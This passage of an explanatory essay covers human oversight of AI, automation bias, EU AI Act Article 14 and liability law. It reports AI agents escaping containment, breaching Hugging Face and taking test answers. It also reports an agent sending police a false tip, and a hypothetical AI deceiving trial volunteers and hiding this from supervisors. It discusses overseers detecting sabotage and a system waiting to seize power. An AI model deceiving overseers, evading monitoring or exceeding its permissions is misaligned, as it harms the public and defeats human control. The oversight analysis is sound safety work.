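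Knowledge and time both mattered in fixing the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

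A recent failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and participants did equally well overall before and after seeing a visible error. But if the effect is real, a single success may make a reviewer careless.

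### When the machine improves

A more accurate system gives its reviewer fewer reasons to stay alert. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, and catches 70 of the 100 errors. The system then improves to being wrong 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer, now inattentive, catches only 3 of the 10 errors. In both cases, the reviewer also changes 1 percent of the correct outputs to wrong ones.

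| | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 70 | 3 |
| Errors that slip through | 30 | 7 |
| New errors the reviewer adds | 9 | 10 |
| Total errors after review | 39 | 17 |

After the improvement, only 7 errors get past the reviewer, down from 30, so the public is better off. But the reviewer now adds very little. At two minutes per output, each error caught takes about 11 hours of review, up from about half an hour. Including the reviewer's own mistakes, the improved system's total is 17 errors with review, compared with 10 without it. A reviewer this inattentive reduces the total only if the system is wrong more than about 3 percent of the time.

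Real reviewers do make harmful changes. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate. Highly trained experts, including physicians, do this most. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

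A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, shows how this can happen. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had help from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Today's models are much stronger, but written cases also favor a model, because a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and notice things that nobody has written down. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians may benefit more from a model when they have had training or when it fits into the way they work.

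The MRI study and these results are compatible. A reviewer helps when their mistakes differ from the machine's and they can tell whose answer to trust. The MRI researchers estimated that hiding the AI's less certain suggestions would have cut automation bias by about 42 percent. But *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that hiding weak suggestions helps only when the person is a better judge than the machine. The benefit would therefore shrink as the machines improve.

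If a machine does better without a reviewer, a skeptic who wanted one only to catch mistakes has good reason to remove the reviewer. Someone worried about loss of control still has a reason to keep one, because a low error rate on ordinary cases doesn't show what a system will do when its goals conflict with its instructions. In the example, keeping the reviewer as a precaution adds seven errors per 1,000 outputs, which in a hospital could be seven misdiagnosed patients.

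Whether review is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. If the three errors that the reviewer catches would have killed someone and the ten that the reviewer adds only lead to a second scan, the skeptic, too, should keep the reviewer.

Separating the power to change an answer from the power to stop the system can reduce the conflict. A hospital could let a proven machine's diagnoses stand and have a person watch for unusual behavior, who could switch the machine off. Because that person couldn't change diagnoses, they would no longer add ten errors per 1,000 outputs.

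Even an inattentive person might do this second job fairly well. Suppose a system tries to sabotage its work ten times and the overseer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each attempt. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Noticing one attempt can be enough to prevent all the later ones, whereas an overseer who catches only three ordinary errors in ten has still failed the other seven patients.

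The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the overseer will recognize the sabotage as something worse than an ordinary mistake and that the system won't learn which attempts go unnoticed. And if the first attempt does irreversible damage, the relevant figure is 30 percent.

People may also lose the skill that oversight requires. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes this argument about specialists who diagnose blood cancer from bone marrow samples. If AI takes over the routine samples, the specialists see fewer cells and may become less able to tell when the AI is wrong. A hospital that wants specialists to be able to take over from the AI will have to keep giving them cases to diagnose without it, even if that is slower.

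### Overseeing agents

A diagnostic tool gives one answer at a time, while an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result. So far, most companies have limited how much agents do without human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68 percent of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Such close oversight eases both worries, but it takes more of people's time as tasks get longer. If a person intervened every ten steps, a 1,000-step task would require about 100 interventions.

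The amount of human review an agent needs depends on more than how often it is right. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make each one 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. One likely explanation is that the second system was better at showing which tasks needed a person's attention. Buyers who look only at accuracy could therefore pay for a lot more review.

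People also behave differently when they delegate whole tasks. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, and others said they looked closely at the code only when something broke. This may have been reasonable, since checking everything would have used up much of the time the agent saved. But someone who checks only whether the program runs would miss an error that passes the tests, whether the agent made it by accident or on purpose.

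*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI will produce more work at AI companies than people can review long before it produces work that experts can't understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will limit the speed of AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to remove that limit by reviewing less or by having another AI review the work.

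The paper also calls approval without comprehension "meaningless". That is true when a person approves code they don't understand, but it isn't true of every kind of approval. A manager who can't follow an agent's code can still decide whether the agent may connect to the internet or change its own monitoring system. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on AI risk, similarly said that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

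Oversight may also become harder as AI systems improve. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how that could happen.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on human oversight, covers only the systems the Act classifies as high-risk, not every powerful model. Most of its clauses help with mistakes, and a few would also help restrain a system.

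| Clause | What it requires | Job it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Suppliers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Both |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Mostly correcting |
| 14(3) | Oversight matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting; the supplier builds the measures in, tells the user organization what to do, or both | Both |
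| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies | Both |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Correcting |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Correcting |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Mostly correcting |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Both |
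| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, with exceptions for some police and border work | Correcting |

A separate rule, Article 26, covers the organizations that use these systems. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, explains that these organizations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The paper adds that a clinician needs time, information and enough independence to challenge the system. Without Article 26, a supplier could build a very good override function and a hospital could still assign it to someone too busy to use it.

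The clause on automation bias looks weak in light of the experiments, because being aware of a bias doesn't stop people from having it. The clinicians in the MRI study followed wrong suggestions despite a warning, and the physicians in the ChatGPT trial did so despite 20 hours of training.

The rule that two people must confirm a match is more promising. If each person independently misses 30 percent of false matches, both will miss only 9 percent. But two people who trust the same machine may make the same mistake, and the second check may add almost nothing if that person can see the first one's answer.

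Bauer points out that Article 14 requires the person overseeing a system to be able to override it, not just be present. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system remains high-risk if the person added to the process can't actually overturn its output. But regulators can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer much more easily than whether the overseer would catch an error. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how well overseers catch errors.

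For someone worried about loss of control, the stop clause is the most useful part of Article 14. It can be hard to satisfy because stopping a system isn't always safe. A hospital can turn off a scheduling assistant and use the phone, but a power company that turns off the software balancing its grid needs staff who can balance it themselves. Article 14 doesn't specifically address systems that try to avoid being stopped, and it generally doesn't cover models that a company is still developing. Like most of the other high-risk rules, it has not yet taken effect.

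### Duties that serve both worries

Four duties would help with both jobs, and the hospital's help-desk agent from the discussion of audits shows how they could work together.

The hospital would first give the agent narrow permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes control over what data an agent can read from "action control", which also limits the tools it can use and what it can do with them. The help-desk agent might be allowed to reset passwords for ordinary staff but not for network administrators. An agent without access to the backups can't delete them, by mistake or on purpose, even when nobody is watching.

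Narrow permissions also make better use of people's attention. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its overseer has 200 minutes to check them. That is 12 seconds per action, too little to catch much. If only 20 of the actions are hard to reverse and the agent needs approval for just those, the overseer can spend ten minutes on each. Ordinary software should decide which actions need approval, because a mistaken or deceptive agent could label a dangerous action as harmless. Some danger would remain, since actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

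To help with that, the hospital would keep a log linking each request to the data the agent used, the actions it took and what happened afterwards. A skeptic would search the log for types of request that the agent often gets wrong, while a security team would look for attempts to exceed its permissions. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and someone needs time to read it.

At least one person on every shift would have the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. The hospital should practice running the help desk without the agent, so that this person isn't afraid to use that authority. It should also expect some false alarms. If the last employee who stopped the agent got into trouble for it, the next one will probably wait too long.

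The hospital would also have to prove that its oversight works. It could slip known errors into the agent's work, where they can't hurt anyone, and count how many the staff catch. If the staff catch all of 50 typical errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that they would catch at least 94 percent of similar ones. If they catch only 15, the hospital should change the process or keep the agent out of that job, as Green recommends. Regular tests might keep people alert, although the coding experiment suggests that the effect of one failure may wear off quickly.

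The two worries call for different test errors. To address the skeptic's worry, the hospital should plant errors that resemble the agent's usual mistakes. To test for loss of control, it should have a skilled tester try to hide harmful actions from the staff, and record both whether they notice and whether they stop the agent. The same staff could catch 90 percent of the ordinary errors and almost none of the hidden harmful actions. The hospital could then trust them to correct the agent's mistakes, but it should not give the agent any permission that is safe only if they catch sabotage.

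## Can liability law deter both kinds of harm?

A hospital's AI agent could pass an audit, work under supervision and still injure a patient. Under liability law, a court then decides who pays. This deters harm to one person fairly well, because the court can measure the loss and collect the money, but it deters catastrophe poorly, because the damage could cost more than the responsible company is worth.

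Arnold and Toner wrote in 2024 that AI ethics advocates and people worried about catastrophe already broadly agreed that developers of unreasonably risky AI should pay for the damage. They agree less about the details. A rule designed either to compensate a misled airline passenger or to prevent a pandemic may not do the other.

### Negligence, strict liability and product defects

Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts usually look at how someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a big car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran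 the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model. Weil thinks a developer that did all the standard testing would usually owe nothing if a criminal got around its safeguards.

Strict liability makes the defendant pay even if it was careful. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will agree if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

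Product liability covers companies that sell defective products, including badly made copies of a sound design, products whose whole design is unsafe, and products with inadequate warnings. American courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Some ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a case over a user's death, argue that ChatGPT failed this consumer-expectations test, as reddogsecurity notes in *Who Pays When It Breaks*.

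If a hospital's prediction tool missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would have to show in a negligence case that the hospital or the toolmaker skipped a reasonable precaution, such as testing the tool on local patients. In a product liability case, the patient could argue that the tool's design was flawed because it relied on antibiotic prescriptions that doctors hadn't yet written. Under strict liability, the patient would need to prove only that the missed alert caused the injury. Even that could be hard, because some patients die of sepsis even when doctors treat them promptly.

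AI's complexity makes proof harder, but courts can sometimes manage without technical details. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

### Who pays when people trust AI too much

Someone who relies too much on AI is often partly to blame, so courts have to decide how much of the loss the company should bear. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the company responsible for all of it. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, seeing no reason for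 a customer to trust one part of the website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is trivial for an airline, but the reasoning addresses overtrust.

A much larger case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driving system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame, finding Tesla 33 percent responsible, and ordered the company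 to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such driving systems had failed in committee that March.

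If the verdict survives, it is good news for skeptics. McGee was plainly careless, yet the jury still held the company liable. Under product law, makers generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and looking away from the road is an obvious way to misuse a car that mostly drives itself. Even if the maker gave a warning, a court may still call the product defective if a safer design was practical. That seems right, since automation bias often persists after a warning.

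The Character.AI cases could have tested how far product law applies to chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son grew attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided the question. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*).

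Companies can also be liable for exaggerating what AI can do. Tesla buyers have sued over the company's promises about "self-driving" cars. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla asked a federal appeals court in September 2026 to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nobody had shown that every buyer saw the disputed statement. This argument is an obstacle for overtrust cases in general, because years of publicity may create false confidence that no buyer can trace to one sentence.

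Sometimes the victim never used the AI, so they couldn't have avoided the harm by being more careful. The solar company Wolf River Electric, for example, claims that false Google search results cost it $24 million in sales in 2024, and it sued for $110 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

### Suing over agents that escaped

The break-in at Hugging Face has led to lawsuits closer to the worry about loss of control. On September 29, 2026, a legal nonprofit called LASST sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a state law that took effect in January. That law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI says the suit is completely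 without merit.

The California law helps with both worries. It would stop an airline from blaming its chatbot for a wrong answer and a developer from blaming an agent that broke out of a test. It doesn't make either company automatically liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that testing advanced models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes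 after the Hugging Face hack*). Both cases were at an early stage in late November.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety by exaggerating how well it could contain its models. The Tesla buyers similarly claim that Tesla exaggerated how well its product worked. Laws against deceptive business practices can therefore address both worries without requiring a judge to decide how capable AI will become.

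The court order Bonta wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models, may matter more than the penalties. It could reduce the danger before anyone suffers a large loss, which ordinary damages can't do. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, or only $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents. A court could count many more, such as one for each user OpenAI misled, and Bonta also wants the company to give up related profits.

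### Why ordinary damages fail for catastrophe

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $10 million a year. If it cares only about money, it has no reason to spend more than that on prevention, or to care whether the harm would be $1 trillion or $2 trillion.

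No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss, and a victim might be unable to prove who caused it. If terrorists used several AI models, a textbook and a skilled biologist to make a virus, each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts are less willing to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime than for a customer's ordinary carelessness. In the worst case, there would be no functioning court or no survivors to bring a case.

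Even a much smaller loss can exceed what a company can pay. If Character.AI went bankrupt, for example, someone who won a large verdict against it might collect only a fraction of the money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it doesn't happen. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors. One hundred people each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million altogether. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages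 as well as the $100,000 in compensation.

The right punitive award depends on how often a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit. To bear the full yearly risk in the earlier example, the company has to expect $100 million a year in punitive damages. If a suitable case has a 1 percent chance of arising each year, the award in each case must be $100 million divided by 0.01, or $10 billion. The table shows the award needed when suitable cases are more or less common.

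| Yearly chance of a suitable near-miss case | Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed in each case | Share of the risk borne by a company that can pay $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $1 billion | All |
| 1% | 100 | $10 billion | All |
| 0.1% | 10 | $100 billion | One fifth |

By the same reasoning, the $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial example would cover the whole risk only if a successful lawsuit were certain to follow the deployment. If half of the victims who could sue either never did or lost for lack of evidence, the awards would have to double.

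OpenAI's lost-control incidents are the nearest real candidates for such suits. The agents at Hugging Face took answers to a test, so ordinary compensation might be small, but a court could ask what else the same containment failure might have caused. If 80 such cases a year all ended in successful suits, damages of only $1.25 million in each would cover the $100 million risk. But so many incidents might also be a reason to think the risk was higher than 1 in 10,000.

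### Objections to charging for near misses

Current American law is an obstacle to awards like these. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes in his summary *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no court has based them on harm that didn't happen. Their size is also a problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution would seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and the ratio in Weil's clinical trial example would be 200 to 1. Even the punitive award in *Benavides*, which was less than five times the compensation, drew opposition from three states.

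Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that legislatures could change the rules. Legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they can't remove a constitutional limit by statute, so courts might still strike down the largest awards.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Given how widely expert estimates vary, a jury that should award $10 billion might award $1 billion or $100 billion. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. This is true, but Weil's formula requires the jury to put a price on extinction, and a regulator can require backups or incident reports without doing so.

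Skeptics and people concerned about catastrophe would also disagree about that number. If a failure creates no risk of catastrophe, the formula adds nothing to ordinary damages, so a skeptic could accept it in principle. But a skeptic would worry that, in practice, a frightened jury might mistake an unreliable chatbot for one that is starting to rebel.

Critics also expect strict liability and large awards to hold back innovation. Weil thinks they would do so only when a system's risks exceed its benefits. But a company doesn't collect all the benefits of its work. A model that helps find a cheap cure may earn its developer far less than the cure is worth to patients, while a court would make the developer pay for all the harm the model causes. Weil would correct this with subsidies for research that benefits the public, which is reasonable if legislators fund them.

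The plan helps least with the loss-of-control scenario that most worries some people, in which a system behaves well until it can seize power. Such a system would give no warning and prompt no lawsuits before then. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award more when the measures that prevent the small harm would also do more to reduce the large risk. He accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need another tool, such as requiring approval before release.

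Heavy damages also give companies a reason to hide near misses. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an internal agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn, the company told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs. A company that could owe a billion dollars in damages for what it found might search its logs less thoroughly. Near-miss damages would therefore work better with mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and penalties for concealment that exceed the damages.

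### What insurers can and can't do

Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that dismissed the risk would then have to convince an insurer that it was right, and would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. Insurers can also encourage precautions that individual customers neglect, as in the Institute for Law & AI's example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but doesn't profit from their safety, while an insurer that covers the whole street does.

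But Tech Policy Press reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission from US regulators to limit their coverage of mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that a working insurance market can both reduce harm and speed up adoption, because customers are more willing to buy technology whose risks someone understands.

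Insurance suits ordinary errors better than catastrophes. After a few years of claims, an insurer could estimate how often an AI booking agent makes a costly mistake and offer a discount for better testing. It has no such record for an AI-caused pandemic. If legislators required coverage that no insurer would sell, they would in effect ban the models concerned, unless a developer could show that it had enough money to cover the damages itself.

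In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited how much the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and required plants to carry insurance up to a certain amount. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. The nuclear cap mostly affects who compensates the victims, because engineers already know how to run a plant safely. But nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and a cap would weaken the incentive to find out.

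Strict liability can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they lose out if the added safety is worth less than the extra they pay to insure against injury. For example, patients might pay more for an AI service to cover the cost of lawsuits, even though their health insurance already covers most injuries. This objection is stronger for everyday mistakes than for a catastrophe that health insurance couldn't cover either.

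### The law in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait to use its rules, because a directive generally binds companies only through national law.

The directive makes clear that software is a product, so victims can recover without proving carelessness. They must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove this, a court can presume it, and the company can then try to prove otherwise. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its customers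 to bear its AI agent's losses.

These rules address much of the skeptics' worry, but they leave gaps. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could claim under them, but a passenger in Moffatt's position, who had lost only money, would need another law. Companies can't claim under the directive either, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. It also covers only products on the market, which excludes models that a developer is still testing.

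The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in other lawsuits over AI, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. The Hugging Face incident revived the debate, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act mostly lets regulators fine companies, which doesn't compensate victims.

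### Proposals in the United States

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations strictly liable when such a model causes a major disruption of critical infrastructure or at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

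The bill would exclude the sepsis tool because the tool does only one task. But the bill would count harm caused by a single event or accumulated over any 12-month period. A popular chatbot that gave 100 people fatal medical advice in a year could therefore qualify, even if each death was a separate accident. In that respect, the bill does more for skeptics than the Illinois audit law, which counts only single incidents.

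Strict liability makes a case easier to prove, but a developer worth $100 billion still couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster. The bill also applies only after a catastrophe, so unlike Weil's plan, it would charge developers nothing for a near miss.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. The act might also cover an unreliable agent that deleted a stranger's files, depending on how the final text defined "unintended". It would be less useful against a criminal who deliberately used a model to attack someone, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

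### Immunity for meeting standards

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability the "stick" and immunity the "carrot". A company would receive immunity in return for accepting outside audits or disclosing more about its models. A company that no longer fears lawsuits may be more willing to reveal its failures.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Doctors would remain responsible for checking the AI's advice. That would put most of the risk on them, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that they miss many of an AI's mistakes. The published information could help a hospital choose a tool, but it wouldn't let a busy doctor spot every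 wrong answer.

California's SB 813, also from 2025, proposed a legal defense for developers certified by an approved private organization. This defense could work for ordinary reliability if certification required good results in the conditions where people use the product. It is harder to justify for catastrophic risk, because nobody knows which standards would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Weil similarly criticizes negligence liability for encouraging companies to adopt established precautions but not to discover better ones.

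Legislators could keep some of the benefit with a narrower bargain that protects a company from punitive damages if it meets the standard and promptly reports its failures, but still makes it compensate victims. The protection would have to exclude the punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying for a catastrophic risk by following rules that didn't reduce it.

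### Developer, deployer or user?

Skeptics have good reason to want the deployer, the organization that puts AI to use, to pay for many failures. A hospital decides whether to test a tool on its own patients and how much time to give its staff to check the results. If only the developer paid, the hospital would have less reason to test the tool or give staff enough time. A careless user should bear some of the loss too, as McGee did.

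Someone worried about catastrophe would usually want the developer held liable, because it knows the most about the model and can change it. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers and users from its new liability and cancels contracts that make them repay the developer. It leaves other legal claims in place, so a victim could still sue a negligent hospital. This division is sensible if courts keep both kinds of claim available. But if a power company gave an unsuitable model control of its grid, the developer might have to pay for a decision it had no part in. Kahn warns that strict liability could push AI companies to take over their customers' business, presumably because they would prefer to control the uses they were liable for.

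The two worries also require different liability standards. Negligence can work well for a brittle product because a court can ask whether the company tested it on realistic tasks and fixed known errors. Calo notes that negligence law has already encouraged better security in computing. But a company whose model might escape control could follow every known precaution and still create an unacceptable risk. Strict liability covers that case, but applying it to every chatbot error could make useful products more expensive without making them much safer.

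The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute would hold their developers strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, even if someone else modified the model. Since developers can't recall downloaded weights, the only sure way to avoid this liability is not to release them. A skeptic who values open models as protection against a few dominant companies would strongly object. The EU's product liability directive is more lenient, exempting free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

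When a product built on an open model fails in an ordinary way, it usually makes more sense to sue the company that adapted the model and sold the product, because that company chose the model and could test the result. If someone uses an open model to make a bioweapon, there may be no such company, only a criminal who downloaded a copy. Weil thinks the original developer could sometimes be liable even for a modified model. But he doesn't think anyone could realistically sue a developer for the less direct harm of helping competitors catch up, which could lead them to release their own models too hastily.

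Courts can also enforce liability against some developers more easily than others. An American court can collect from an American company, but it may be unable to collect from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States. A strict rule could therefore discourage American open-weight releases while foreign ones continued. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts hosts, so a victim of a foreign model couldn't use the new rule against the American company that hosted it. Legislators could partly address this by making commercial hosts liable when courts can't collect from the developer, though that wouldn't help victims of someone who ran the model on their own computer.

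## Do warnings about powerful AI make people trust today's AI too much?

Some skeptics think that warnings about AI catastrophe do harm even when they are sincere. They argue that talk of superhuman AI makes today's weak systems look competent, so people trust them too much, and that it draws attention, money and legislation away from harms that AI already causes. If either claim is right, skepticism about AI and concern about catastrophe compete in public debate even where they support the same rules. Experiments have found little evidence that the warnings distract people from present harms, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether they make people trust today's AI too much.

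### How a warning could make weak AI look strong

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who looks for glitches in AI systems, argues that warnings about powerful AI can make people trust today's AI too much. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes conferences where speakers treat artificial general intelligence as six to ten years away. Officials who keep hearing that today's chatbots will soon lead to a superhuman mind may conclude that the chatbots are already good enough for limited jobs, and so give brittle systems more authority than their performance justifies.

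The argument also covers the words people use to describe a model's failures. If a model gives false answers about what it has done, calling this a malfunction lowers people's trust in the product, while calling the model "deceptive" suggests that it can think and plan, which also makes it sound powerful. Salvaggio adds that this language hides the company's role, since it makes the model seem to choose its own goals.

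The charge is older than the current debate. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who says an app can control people's minds repeats the company's sales pitch to advertisers.

Salvaggio's argument is weakest in the step from fear of AI to trust in it. People who rely on a machine usually believe that it is competent and that it will do what they want. Warnings about loss of control may strengthen the first belief, but they should weaken the second. A hospital manager who thinks an AI agent is brilliant and deceitful has a good reason not to give it the hospital's passwords. The argument works better for systems that seem too simple to have goals of their own. The same manager might fear a future superintelligence and still assume that today's simpler AI can read a scan.

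### What experiments show about trust

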